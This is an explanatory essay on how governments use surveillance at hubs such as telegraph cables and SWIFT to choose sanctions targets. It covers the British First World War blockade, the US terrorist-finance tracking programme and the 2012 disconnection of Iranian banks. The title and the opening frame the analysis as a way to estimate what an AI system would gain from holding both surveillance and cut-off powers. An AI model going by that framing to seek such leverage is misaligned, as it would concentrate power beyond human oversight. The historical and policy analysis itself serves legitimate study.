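# How surveillance at financial and trade hubs guides sanctions, and what an AI holding both powers would gain

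## Hubs, transaction records and the legal power to cut someone off

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on dealings with a country, firm or person to punish them or change what they do. *Economic Sanctions*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists three common forms: denying access to the US financial system, freezing assets under US jurisdiction, and prohibiting exports. In the classic version, a country closes its own market to an adversary. A newer version works through institutions that handle transactions between others, such as the New York banks through which two foreign firms pay each other in dollars.

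A hub is an institution through which a large share of a network's traffic passes. Whoever has authority over a hub can read its records and order it to stop serving someone. Governments do both. It is less clear how often they use the records to decide whom to cut off, and whether holding both powers gives a government much more than the sum of what each would bring alone. The answers matter for judging sanctions policy and for estimating what an AI system would gain from holding both powers.

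### Why networks form hubs

In 2016, about 11,000 institutions used SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Letting each of them pay any other over private lines would take about 60 million lines, compared with 11,000 if each connects to one shared centre.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman give the standard account of how such hubs arise and what states do with them. They draw on several mechanisms from network research. Newcomers to a growing network are slightly more likely to connect to a member that already has many connections, so small early leads compound. A service also becomes more useful to each user as others join it. Central members learn more from the traffic than anyone else, which makes them even more attractive as partners.

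A hub can become dominant without anyone intending it. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors and a number of European banks worried about depending on Citibank's system, so they built SWIFT, which sent its first message in 1977. Twenty years later the European Commission concluded that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to admit a wider range of institutions, which brought more banks into it.

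Leaving a network is hard because a bank that quits alone loses contact with every bank that stays, and a rival network has to persuade many banks to move at about the same time. Farrell and Newman claim this only for the short to medium term, and not for every market. Oil, for example, has enough buyers and sellers that no single point controls the trade.

*The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021), a review of the follow-up volume, connects the argument to betweenness centrality, a standard measure that roughly counts how many of the shortest routes between other pairs of members run through a given member. In a network where every bank connects only to one centre, the centre lies on every such route. A country with a big economy can refuse to trade with you. Authority over a hub gives a country a different kind of strength, the ability to see and interrupt your trade with others.

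### The panopticon effect, the chokepoint effect and their two conditions

Farrell and Newman name the two powers. The panopticon effect is the information advantage a state gains by reading what passes through a hub. They take the word from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub. Both depend on how hard the hub is to avoid, because officials can see and block little if the target has an equally good route elsewhere.

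To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub. In practice, the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China have this, and few others do. Where a hub falls under more than one jurisdiction, the governments may have to act together. The state also needs domestic laws that let officials demand records or order a cut-off, and an agency with the staff to do it.

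The second condition explains why some states hold one power and not the other. American agencies collected huge amounts of internet traffic after 2001 because so much of it passed through American companies and cables. But the government had no comparable legal means of making those companies shut foreigners out, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. In finance, the United States had both powers. Since the mid-2000s, a single Treasury under secretary has overseen the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which includes an intelligence office; the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports from banks; and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which imposes sanctions.

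Farrell and Newman nevertheless treat the two effects as separate strategies. In their account, the Treasury searches SWIFT's records for terrorist money, and in a separate episode the United States and Europe force SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. They explain when a state can use each effect, but not how information from one would improve the use of the other. They come closest when they quote Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official, who said that SWIFT data could allow a whole support network "to be exposed and disrupted", but his remark leaves out the many steps between exposing a network and disrupting it.

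Officials can identify some sanctions targets with little surveillance. They don't need payment records to know that a country has a central bank, for example. But they can't list a trading company that secretly buys parts for a missile programme if they have never heard of it. If records guide sanctions anywhere, it should be against hidden targets like this one.

### What each intermediary sees in a dollar payment

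Suppose a trading company in Dubai owes $400,000 to a pump maker in Malaysia. Neither firm is American, but the debt is in dollars, and banks settle most dollar debts on the books of banks in the United States. The trading company's bank therefore holds an account at a New York bank, called a correspondent account, so that its customers can pay in dollars. The pump maker's bank holds one at a different New York bank.

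The Dubai bank debits its customer and sends a payment order over SWIFT to its New York correspondent. No money has moved between the banks yet. *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, in the US bank regulators' FFIEC examination manual, explains that SWIFT is a messaging network and that the funds travel through correspondent accounts or the American transfer systems Fedwire and CHIPS. So the New York correspondent takes $400,000 out of the Dubai bank's account and sends it over Fedwire or CHIPS to the second New York bank. That bank adds the sum to the Malaysian bank's account, and the Malaysian bank credits the pump maker.

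The Dubai bank knows most about the payer. It has the account history and the papers the company filed when it opened the account, perhaps including a declaration of who owns it. SWIFT has the message, which gives the names of payer and payee, their banks, the amount, the date, and whatever the payer wrote about the purpose. The New York banks have much the same. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* summarises the American rules, which require each bank involved in a transfer of $3,000 or more to collect and keep certain information about it. A companion regulation, the "travel rule", requires the sender's bank and any intermediary bank to pass on largely the same details. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Funds Transfers*, a guide for compliance staff, an intermediary bank has to keep only the payment order it received. It holds no file on the trading company,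 which is not its customer.

So the New York bank often cannot tell who really owns the payer. If the Dubai company is a front company, a firm that trades or pays on behalf of a hidden party, its order may still give a genuine registered name and address and a believable purpose, and can mislead the bank even when every detail is accurate.

In a cover payment, the New York banks may see even less. The Dubai bank sends its customer's instruction straight to the Malaysian bank and settles separately, with a bank-to-bank transfer through New York. Unless the second message repeats the customers' details, the New York banks see only a transfer between two foreign banks. The FFIEC therefore tells examiners to check that cover payment messages include complete information on both the originator and the beneficiary.

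Sanction Scanner's *Correspondent Banking AML*, a blog post by a vendor with something to sell, describes how banks have replaced the older SWIFT formats for cross-border payments with ISO 20022, a standard with separate fields for names, structured addresses and purpose codes. This helps anyone monitoring payments, because software can filter separate fields much more easily than a block of free text. A sender can still enter a false purpose, and the software won't detect that by filtering the field.

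An analyst can learn very little from one payment, but from thousands might learn that five companies with no obvious connection share an address and pay the same supplier in the same week. A New York bank that notices something like this must file a confidential suspicious activity report with FinCEN. Because FinCEN receives reports from many banks, it can combine information that each bank saw separately. When it looked for Iran's front companies, it used records from American correspondent banks of this kind.

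### From a record to a cut-off

It takes roughly seven steps to get from a suspicious pattern to a frozen account. The middle steps follow the Treasury Office of Inspector General's description of OFAC's procedure in *TFI’s Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024).

1. Lead. Something draws an analyst's attention to a name. It may be a bank's report or a match in payment data, but also an informant or a tip from a foreign government.
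2. Map of counterparties. The analyst lists who pays the firm, whom it pays and through which banks, then does the same for the names that turn up.
3. Evidence file. An OFAC investigator gathers material from several sources into an "evidentiary memorandum", which argues that the target meets the legal criteria.
4. Review. OFAC's managers and lawyers clear the file. It then typically goes to the Departments of Justice and State, and to other agencies as needed.
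5. Listing. OFAC's director signs a blocking memorandum, and the name goes onto the public list of Specially Designated Nationals. The formal act of naming a target is a designation.
6. Blocking by banks. American banks check customers and payments against the list and freeze what matches. Many foreign banks drop the target as well, since they do not want to lose their own access to dollars.
7. Observation of the reaction. Analysts watch where the business goes next, and any new name or route is a fresh lead.

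Patrick O'Brien, then an assistant secretary of the Treasury, described the early part of this process in *Speech Prepared for Delivery at The Washington Institute for Near East Policy* (2008). Several times a week, staff from his division's offices met its leadership to discuss particular targets. The intelligence office presented what it had gathered on the target from all its sources, and OFAC and FinCEN added their own data. The group then considered what the Treasury could do, including listing the target, taking regulatory action or acting quite informally.

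O'Brien also argued for the last step, cutting people off. He said a listing can expose money trails that lead to previously unknown financiers, and that it pushes terrorists towards costlier and riskier ways of moving money, where they are easier to detect. If so, cutting people off produces information as well as using it up. But he was an official speaking for his own division and listing the policy's purposes, and he did not measure how often these effects occur. A target that moves from banks to cash couriers could equally disappear from view.

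The numbered order also slightly oversimplifies how the process starts. OFAC officials told the Inspector General's auditors that policy drives the process. Senior leaders meet frequently to review possible targets, and OFAC keeps a "target matrix" that rates the likely impact of each listing as low, moderate or high. In many cases, then, somebody has already decided to put pressure on a country or an armed group before analysts look for names that fit. Records can still determine which names they find.

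### The main American instruments

Four instruments do most of the work in the United States, each with its own threshold.

| Instrument | What it does | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC designation | Freezes the target's property within American reach and bars Americans from dealing with it | "Reason to believe" that the target meets the criteria for the sanctions programme |
| Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act | Lets the Treasury name a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and bar it from US correspondent accounts | Reasonable grounds for concluding that the bank is such a concern |
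| Secondary sanctions | Penalise third parties, often foreign banks, for dealing with a sanctioned party | Varies by law; often that the bank knowingly handled a significant transaction |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Requires a licence, which Commerce often refuses, before a listed firm can receive American goods or technology | Reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that the firm acts or may act against US security or foreign policy interests |

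The first four of Section 311's five "special measures" let the Treasury gather information by requiring American banks to keep extra records or find out who is behind an account, and only the fifth lets it close the account. The Entity List has its greatest reach abroad when Commerce pairs it with the foreign direct product rule. Wilse-Samson explains in *Foundations of Economic Statecraft* that this pairing can stop designated Chinese firms from getting chips made anywhere in the world with American equipment.

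All of these thresholds are far below what a prosecutor needs for a conviction, and no judge has to approve a listing in advance. A person on OFAC's list can ask to be removed any number of times, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Rakhimov v. Gacki* (2020), and can then go to court. These challenges are unlikely to succeed, and the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Joumaa v. Mnuchin* (2020) helps show why. OFAC had listed Ayman Joumaa in 2011 after concluding that he laundered as much as $200 million a month in drug money. When he contested the listing, OFAC asked him about his relationship with 150 people and entities, and he replied with more than a thousand pages of argument. The appeals court ruled against him. It applied a "highly deferential" standard, left him with the burden of showing that the original grounds were false or out of date, and asked whether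 the evidence as a whole was adequate, without requiring any single piece to be enough.

A standard this low matters a lot for the use of hub records, because a pattern of payments usually has some innocent explanation and rarely proves anything alone. An official can combine the pattern with an informant's statement and a company registration, and the three together may meet the standard. The low standard also means that a listing's survival in court is fairly weak evidence of targeting precision, the share of those cut off who were in fact doing what the authority wanted to stop.

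### Three questions to ask of every case

What did the authorities see at the hub? What public evidence is there that this information shaped their choice of target? What happened after the cut-off?

Subpoenas, bank regulations and international agreements describe the data, so we can often establish, at least in outline, what the authorities saw. The effects of cutting someone off are harder to establish. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) recommends that US agencies set targets for judging whether their measures work, and finds that Russia got around some of those measures. It also estimates that Russia's economy grew about 6 percentage points less in 2022 than it might have without that year's events. Those events include the invasion as well as the sanctions, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of the sanctions. Removal from a sanctions list also doesn't prove that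 the target reformed. When the Treasury took the Hungarian politician Antal Rogan off its list in 2025, a critic quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says* (2025) insisted that nothing about Rogan's conduct had changed.

Whether the records shaped the choice is the hardest thing to establish, partly because the files are closed. Joumaa, who was suing, received the unclassified parts of his file and summaries of the rest. Everyone else gets a press release, which can be very vague. Sanction Law's *You’ve Been Listed Due to [REDACTED]*, a sanctions lawyer's commentary, criticizes the stated grounds for listing a man named Hejeij. One was that he had invested in infrastructure that Hezbollah uses, which could mean a road. The lawyer accepts that OFAC may have had strong evidence and good reasons to protect its sources,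 but an outsider cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

Opening the files would only partly show how much payment records contribute to sanctions listings. Investigators write the evidentiary memorandum to show that a target qualifies and to defend the listing against a legal challenge, not to record how they found the target. A payment record could supply the original lead but never appear in the file, because an open source made the same point without exposing anything secret. Or an informant could supply the lead and investigators could add payment records later as support, in which case the file would overstate the records' role. Since OFAC draws on several sources for each memorandum, even the investigator might struggle to say whether the listing would have gone ahead without one of them.

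Officials also decide not to sanction some suspects. The Inspector General's auditors reviewed 81 sanctions decisions from 2017 and 2018. Twelve concerned requests to be removed from the list. Of the other 69, 44 ended in a designation and 25 did not. If payment records sometimes persuade officials that a suspect is harmless or not worth pursuing, any such cases in this sample would be among those 25, and press releases don't mention them.

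The remaining evidence varies in quality. An official document that links a specific record to a named target is about the best evidence available. An official's general claim that such data "contributed" to listings is some evidence, but agencies that want to keep their access to the data have a strong incentive to make it. Timing is weaker evidence. If the Treasury searches a set of records in March and lists a firm in June, the search may have found the firm, or an informant inside the firm may have been reporting to the Treasury since January.

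## British interception and trade blacklists in the First World War

Britain's economic blockade of Germany is a good first case because historians can now read many of the files. Britain wanted to stop Germany from trading by sea. But Germany could buy goods through neutral neighbours such as Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, so British officials had to work out which neutral firms were buying for Germany.

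Britain and France controlled the undersea telegraph cables, and Britain destroyed Germany's transatlantic cables when war broke out. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, Ferris (2016) finds that Britain read most of the messages crossing the Atlantic in 1914 and 1915, and all of them from 1916. It had little need to break codes, because firms wrote mostly in plain language or in commercial codes that Britain had copies of.

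A censor who had read a cable could pass it, delay it or block it, so the same official could produce both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe. Officials used the word "intercept" for both reading and blocking. In practice, governments only read radio messages. Stopping one would have meant jamming the entire transatlantic link, which no government did because each wanted to keep sending and listening.

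### Meat and copper in the autumn of 1914

At first the British government hadn't settled its blockade policy. Reports from several sources, especially cable intercepts, then showed that American firms were sending Germany large supplies through neighbouring countries. Chicago meatpackers shipped 23 million pounds of meat and lard to Denmark, itself a big meat exporter. Copper, which Germany needed for munitions and mostly imported, was pouring into Italy, Scandinavia and Switzerland.

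Ferris says copper shipments rose from 8 million tons a year to 33 million tons in four months, which cannot be right, and his "tons" are almost certainly pounds. *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (Page, 1915), a cable from the US ambassador, reproduces a note in which the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, quoted American export returns. Over the months from the start of the war to late December, exports to a group of countries that included Scandinavia and Switzerland rose from 7.3 million in 1913 to 35.3 million in 1914, and those to Italy rose from 15.2 million to 36.3 million. The printed note has a sterling sign before each figure, but the unit must be pounds in weight, because The Spectator (1915) reported the Italian increase as 21 million pounds of copper, which matches the difference. If Ferris's figure is also in pounds, his 33 million would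 be about 15,000 tons, still a huge increase for small countries.

Britain seized most of these shipments and paid for them, then tightened its rules. The intercepts first helped persuade ministers that they had a problem, and only later helped officials choose between firms.

### From a cable to a seized cargo

A naval officer who boarded a ship in the North Atlantic could read the names of the people due to receive the cargo but could not tell who they were, so the decisions had to come from London. *Evasion or Enforcement* (Cobb, 2017) and Ferris's work together show how this process worked.

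Censors read the cables and letters and sent copies of anything commercial to the departments concerned, and clerks indexed them. The first index sorted messages by date and by twenty groups of commodities. This helped clerks follow trade in a commodity such as copper, but it was nearly useless for following a firm, because two cables from the same merchant on the same day could end up in different files. In mid-1915 the Trade Clearing House, the intelligence branch of the War Trade Department, re-indexed and cross-referenced everything under the names of people, firms and ships. According to The National Archives' *Ministry of Blockade* catalogue entry, the government renamed the branch the War Trade Intelligence Department in March 1916. Its index eventually held hundreds of thousands of names, and a clerk could pull every reference to any of them at once.

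Most neutral ships called at a British control port voluntarily. In the second half of 1916, only 63 of the 2,359 that crossed the Atlantic escaped inspection. Officials telegraphed the names on the cargo list to London, where the intelligence department checked them against the card index and reported to the Contraband Committee. The committee could release the ship, have part of the cargo unloaded, or send ship and cargo to the Prize Court, which ruled on whether Britain could keep them. In mid-1916, a separate committee that handled blacklisting began working through the department's references on suspects, intending to cover the whole index.

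Britain had penalties besides detention. It dominated the supply of coal for ships' engines, so it could deny fuel to shipping lines that refused its rules. It could also deny firms cable service, British goods or bank credit.

The Prize Court was much more demanding than an American sanctions office is today. The government needed evidence to win, and it lost some cases. One of its lawyers wrote during the war that without intercepted letters the government would fail to secure half the goods in court, and that without intercepted cables as well it would secure less than one per cent. He was arguing for keeping the censorship, but the head of his department said much the same after the war.

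Intercepts played a smaller role in the best-known case. In November 1914 Britain stopped four ships, including the *Kim*, carrying American meat and lard to Copenhagen. British consuls in Chicago and Copenhagen had provided the tip, and intercepts had given only hints. After the re-indexing in 1915, clerks found old cables proving that two of the six meatpacking firms had planned to sell to Germany. Yet the government's lawyers privately credited their success largely to statistics showing that Denmark could not have absorbed so much meat. They said the cables supplied an "atmosphere of suspicion" but surprisingly little direct evidence of where the cargo was going.

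### The public blacklist and the secret one

An Act of December 1915 let the British government forbid its subjects to trade with named firms in neutral countries if those firms had enemy nationality or associations. The government first published the names, known as the Statutory List, on 29 February 1916 and added American firms in July. The US consul general in London counted 85 American firms in a telegram, *The Consul General at London (Skinner) to the Secretary of State* (Skinner, 1916).

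The government also kept a longer, confidential General Black List. Cobb explains that the government treated class A firms as enemies and denied them shipments, cables and correspondence. It kept class B firms under surveillance and usually denied them the same things.

Skinner saw only "a shadowy difference" between the lists. British merchants faced clear legal penalties for trading with firms on the public list and uncertain consequences for trading with firms on the secret one. In practice, they avoided firms on either list. When a London company wanted to do business with Herskovits of New York, which was not on the public list, Skinner had the American ambassador ask what the law was. The Foreign Office replied that it had advised British firms against trading with Herskovits and could not imagine any of them ignoring the advice.

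The United States protested against the blacklist on 26 July 1916. In a note reprinted in a newspaper held by the archive Papers Past, it complained that the list's effects reached far beyond British merchants. Neutral shipping lines refused cargo from listed firms for fear of losing their coal, neutral bankers refused them loans, and neutral merchants would not sign contracts with them for fear of being listed too. A U.S. State Department memorandum names one company, Morris, that was afraid to trade with a listed firm for this reason. Robert Cecil, the minister in charge of the blockade, told the Commons that the criticism rested largely on misapprehension and that Britain had already published lists for most neutral countries (Hansard, 1916). In September, Congress authorised retaliation. The dispute mattered much less after April 1917, when the United States entered the war and adopted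 the British restrictions.

### One company under investigation for most of 1916

E. J. Lavino and Co. of Philadelphia imported manganese and chrome ore and made alloys for steelworks. In July 1915 a British consul reported on shipments of tungsten ore from Chile. His report led to a list of American metal importers, which named "A Lavino" as sales agent for another company and included several firms with German names. The embassy in Washington forwarded the list that November.

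In January 1916 the Colonial Office asked whether this was the Lavino the ambassador had just reported on favourably. The Trade Clearing House searched its cards and found three Lavino businesses, all in Philadelphia. The first entry was for metal merchants who had once been agents for Prussian mines but were "considered reliable". The second contained only what the embassy had sent. According to the third, the firm had received contraband ore from German companies in South America. An admiral on the Contraband Committee, who got the founder's initials wrong, was not very worried because the firm had signed a guarantee not to supply the enemy.

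A report then came in from Rio de Janeiro that a manager named Schmitt, whose company exported manganese, had boasted of how easy it was to smuggle the ore to Germany. His shipments generally went to "E. J. Wavino" in Philadelphia. The intelligence department found wireless intercepts that apparently linked Schmitt's company to Thun, a Danish citizen living in Berlin. Other telegrams mentioned payments of $375,000 and $60,000.

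Officials needed months of correspondence and interviews to make sense of this. The larger sum came from a clause requiring Lavino to pay 75 per cent of an invoice if his ships were late collecting the ore. The smaller one had gone openly through a British bank. In another cable, Thun had apparently asked permission to sell 15,000 tons of ore outside the contract, but nobody answered and the ore went to US Steel.

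While Lavino was under suspicion, the British consul general in New York told his supplier to stop doing business with him and not to deliver ore that was at sea and already paid for. Lavino protested that his ore went into steel for Allied munitions. In September the Foreign Office told the French that it had no evidence he had sent anything to Germany, directly or indirectly, and that he could have ore under safeguards. The intelligence department said three times that autumn that there were no grounds at all for objecting to delivery, and one official remarked that Lavino had "had a good fright".

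France still refused to let Lavino receive ore from its colony of New Caledonia, so he investigated the United States Nickel Company, which did receive it. He reported that the company was selling the ore to a trading house, although it was supposed to use the ore itself. Lavino had an obvious commercial motive, but the Admiralty agreed that the French shipper, Ballande, was the real gap in the controls. Foreign Office staff had hesitated to raise the matter because Ballande was a banker and a member of the French parliament.

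Thun did have German sympathies, as the intercepts had suggested. Cobb reports a letter from September 1916 in which Thun thanked the German foreign minister for a vase, a gift for his work on relations between Denmark and Germany. But the officials needed to know where Lavino's ore went after it reached Philadelphia, and the intercepts could not show that.

### Banks that Britain could see but hesitated to punish

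German banks used neutral banks to buy neutral currencies in New York and pay for goods abroad. Britain had good intelligence on these transactions and could hurt an offending bank just by withdrawing its cable service. In August 1915 it told British firms that it would soon cut off the Irving Bank of New York, which promptly offered to drop its German business. Britain accepted, largely because it could check the promise by reading the cables.

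Yet the blockade barely touched finance until the autumn of 1916. Ferris explains that the Treasury and the Bank of England were afraid of scaring foreign banks away from London, and that they saw the city's place at the centre of world finance as one of the things the war was meant to protect. Britain then set up a Finance Section, but it too had to avoid driving neutral bankers to New York. Between July 1916 and February 1917, German banks sold $135 million through neutral banks in New York, apparently as much as they wanted to.

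Having both powers was not enough. A hub is valuable to its owner partly because foreigners choose to use it, and shutting some out gives others a reason to leave. Information also failed to reach decision-makers. In 1915 the Treasury and the Foreign Office approved a shipment of Dutch gold without seeing Admiralty intercepts showing that it would benefit Germany. The following year the Royal Navy seized cargoes of Colombian coffee that British banks had helped finance.

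### Did interception make the blockade selective?

Ferris writes that a blockade is easily used as "a battleaxe rather than a scalpel", but that intelligence let Britain wield it "with some accuracy". His best example comes from early 1915, when the British minister in Copenhagen vouched for five Danish firms that wanted to import lard. Intercepts soon showed that four of them were trading with Germany. Without the intercepts, Britain would have had to trust or refuse all five, and either would have been a mistake.

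Grey wrote in his note that 773 steamships had left the United States for the Netherlands, Italy and Scandinavia in the first five months of the war, and that 45 of them, about 6 per cent, had cargo placed before the Prize Court. But he was answering American complaints and wanted the number to look small. A low rate of seizure also doesn't show that the British seized the right cargoes, particularly in months when, by Ferris's account, clerks were overlooking many of the key messages.

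Cable censorship appears to have been less precise. British censors read 80 million cables during the war and its aftermath, and 11 million, about one in seven, were delayed or stopped after government departments had looked at them. The Ministry of Munitions had some neutral firms' cables blocked or delayed to keep those firms from bidding against it for American metals, a purpose unrelated to catching smugglers.

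The blacklists are even harder to defend as precise. Skinner noticed that Britain had left out some firms of German origin that had bought British and French war bonds, and he was fairly sure that other omitted firms were more objectionable than those it had named. He was an American official reporting on a policy that hurt American business, so his judgement should be treated with some caution, though the detail about the bonds is specific. A British report for 1917, reprinted in Papers Past's *The "Black List"*, shows that the list was also meant to weaken the finances of German-linked firms and even force them into liquidation. The report claims that German commerce in the Far East was almost completely destroyed. Given these aims, a German merchant in Shanghai could be a correct target without having shipped anything to Germany.

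Neither Ferris nor Cobb gives a figure for how precisely the blacklists were targeted, and the secret list would make one very hard to produce. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that interception helped Britain tell honest importers from dishonest ones when officials were examining a particular firm or cargo and had time to investigate.

### What the reading cost

The difficulty was finding time to check cargoes against the intercepted telegrams. Arnold-Forster, a naval officer who worked on the blockade, recalled that the cargo lists of ten or twenty ships might arrive in a single morning. Two or three of the lists could run to 200 or 300 items each, and each item might be the subject of five to fifty telegrams, some under false names. On those figures, checking one long list properly meant finding between 1,000 and 15,000 telegrams.

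The cable censorship staff grew from 10 people at the start to 95 by December 1916 and 802 in mid-1918. The War Trade Intelligence Department had 333 staff by late 1918, of whom 46 kept the index, 79 wrote and edited reports, and only 20 worked on blacklists. These totals exclude the people who opened the post, which Cobb puts at some 630 million packets, and the consuls who followed up leads abroad.

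The work also took skill, because commercial telegrams were short and full of trade jargon, and a disguised deal might make sense only to someone who had read many messages between the same parties. The department recruited two women from the indexing staff of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Several hundred women worked in the War Trade Department, where Treasury rules held their pay at or below the bottom of the starting scale for comparable men. The intelligence department's eight women officers earned roughly two-thirds of what the men did.

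Very few of the intercepted messages led to action. The Ministry of Munitions received a million cables and letters from the censors, 40,000 of them for its advice, and sent 1,500 letters of warning or enquiry. Software can now do much of this sorting and name-matching, but faster searches would have shortened only part of the Lavino inquiry, which also depended on interviews and on replies from three continents.

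By 1916 Britain was relying more on rationing, which gave each neutral country a quota of imports based largely on its normal pre-war trade. Cecil preferred it to blacklists and guarantees, and wrote that "any attempt to follow each consignment is almost certain to fail". Arnold-Forster came to agree, mainly because traders could hide the evidence faster than officials could gather it. Ferris thinks both men overstated their case, since the Prize Court still wanted proof about particular cargoes, but he accepts that rationing worked better and cost less. It relied on trade statistics and required far fewer decisions about individual firms. But once Denmark had used up its quota of lard, even honest Danish importers could get no more.

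## SWIFT: searches for terrorist money and the disconnection of Iranian banks

The US Treasury has searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money since 2001, and in 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The searches and the disconnection had different targets and followed separate rules, whereas a British cable censor could read a telegram and stop it under the same orders. Writers on sanctions often discuss the searches and the disconnection together, which makes it easy to assume that the searches helped decide which banks to disconnect.

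### How the Treasury got the records

Governments wanted SWIFT's records well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asked for access so that it could trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator and saying officials should ask the banks that made the payments. Farrell and Newman report that it resisted for much of the 1990s and gave in after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

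SWIFT kept a second copy of its records in Virginia, where the US government could subpoena them. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, began sending it administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first asking a judge. The resulting Terrorist Finance Tracking Program stayed secret until newspapers exposed it in June 2006. In a State Department report from the same day, *U.S. Defends Use of Bank Messaging System to Track Terrorists* (2006), Stuart Levey, the Treasury under secretary in charge, defended the program. He said that SWIFT captured roughly 80 per cent of international financial transactions, and that the Treasury had queried tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

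### What an analyst may look for

SWIFT hands over records in bulk. Each request specifies message types and regions, and normally covers four weeks. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* describes tighter restrictions on searching the records. Before searching, an analyst must record existing information that links the subject to terrorism or its financing. The rules forbid searches for any other purpose, and specifically exclude counter-proliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear and similar weapons). They also forbid data mining and automated profiling. Analysts see only completed payments, so the programme cannot stop them.

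This rules out scanning the records for suspicious patterns among unknown companies, so an analyst has to start from a name. Suppose investigators suspect a man in Beirut of raising money for Hezbollah, and a search on his accounts shows four payments to a trading company in Lusaka that nobody had heard of. To look at the company's other payments, the analyst must record why it, too, has a link to terrorism. That gets harder with each step away from the original suspect.

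Overseers, three of them appointed by SWIFT and one by the European Commission, check every search. The Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the sixth review by European and American officials, records 29,807 searches by analysts between December 2018 and November 2021. The overseers questioned 697, mostly as routine audits, and stopped or blocked 114, about 0.4 per cent of all searches. Roughly half of the 114 were stopped or blocked because the search terms were too broad or contained a misspelt name or two swapped digits in an account number. In the other half, about 56 searches, the subject was too weakly connected to terrorism.

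So the limit on following a chain is enforced, though it rarely stops anyone. That may be because the analysts knew the rules well or because the overseers were easy to satisfy. The European team found no breach in a random sample of 20 searches, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. Even if one search in twenty had broken the rules, a sample of that size would contain no breach more than a third of the time.

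### What the data contributed to designations

In an annex to the same review, the Treasury states that the data "directly informed" six terrorist designations during the period. It also names five sets of designations that came out of investigations using the data:

- a Kenya-based facilitator for Islamic State (September 2018)
- a leader of a Malian jihadist group who was involved in an attack on the Malian army (July 2019)
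- a network of Hezbollah money launderers in Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo (December 2019)
- a network of Hezbollah financiers and officials in Qatar, Kuwait and Lebanon (September 2021)
- companies in Zambia that two Hezbollah financiers in Lebanon were using (January 2022)

These statements are fairly strong evidence because they concern identifiable targets. Payment records should matter most for hidden targets like the Zambian companies, whereas officials may learn of a man who takes part in an attack on an army without checking any bank records.

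The items listed in the annex cannot simply be the six designations, because the first and last fall outside the review period. Two of the items are whole networks, and the Treasury doesn't say whether it counts people or rounds of listings. It also doesn't say whether a SWIFT message first revealed a target or supported a case that investigators had already built, and "directly informed" could describe either.

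The rules make this harder to trace. Authorities may use the data only as leads and cannot present it in a criminal trial, so they have to find other evidence for the same facts. The court file may then not mention the payment record, as can happen with OFAC's own files. The Treasury told the reviewers that it does not and could not track where investigators had used a lead to gather evidence for court.

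The Treasury's questions and answers report more than 160,930 leads shared with European authorities through December 2022. But each lead summarises one relevant transaction, and a single report to Europol, the EU's police agency, contained 507 of them. In the period of the sixth review, the Treasury ran searches for 464 European requests. Searches for 262 of them produced 47,845 leads, and the other 202 produced none. The Treasury argues that an empty result can also be useful, since it may mean that the suspect avoids banks.

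Most of the published successes are police cases. In one, investigators in France uncovered people who bought anonymous prepaid coupons in tobacco shops and converted them into cryptocurrency for al-Qaeda, and police arrested 29. Most of the nearly 30,000 searches probably had nothing to do with sanctions, so the small number of designations they produced, six in three years, is a poor measure of how well the data works for that purpose.

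In terrorism cases, the law gives OFAC a role in both surveillance and sanctions. OFAC issues the subpoenas, its director gives final approval to requests for European data, and it also decides whom to list as terrorists. The Treasury's 2007 notice in the Federal Register cites Executive Order 13224 as its authority, the same 2001 order that lets the Treasury freeze terrorists' property. But when OFAC lists a Zambian company, banks carry out the blocking, while SWIFT supplies information and doesn't disconnect anyone.

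### How Iranian banks lost SWIFT in 2012

The push to disconnect Iranian banks began in January 2012, when United Against Nuclear Iran, a campaign group set up by prominent American policymakers in the 2000s, wrote to SWIFT and accused Iran of using the system to pay for its nuclear programme, terrorism and repression at home. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU prohibited financial messaging companies from serving the Iranian institutions it had targeted. Lazaro Campos, then SWIFT's chief executive, said the EU's decision forced SWIFT to act and called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

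Farrell and Newman think neither the EU nor the United States could easily have disconnected Iranian banks from SWIFT alone. The EU had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, but it is slow to use financial power, and they doubt it would have acted without American pressure. The United States would have struggled to force SWIFT, a Belgian company, to act if Europe had been united in opposition.

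The number of banks disconnected is uncertain. Farrell and Newman cite a March 2012 New York Times headline that put it at "as many as 30", and add that Iran's central bank was among those cut off. SWIFT's annual review for 2010 counted 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions among its users. If both figures are about right, a dozen or more Iranian users stayed connected, so somebody chose which institutions to cut off. Payment records could in principle have helped with that choice.

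The selection of Iranian banks came from European governments' earlier decisions about which ones to list, not from SWIFT. News reports and the campaign group's own statement describe SWIFT as cutting off the institutions already under EU sanctions.

Farrell and Newman's account of the disconnection offers no evidence that SWIFT data helped governments decide to cut off the Iranian banks. Neither do the sixth joint review or the descriptions of the tracking programme that the Treasury and SWIFT have published. The case therefore shows that governments used the same hub for surveillance and exclusion, but it doesn't prove that the two powers worked together.

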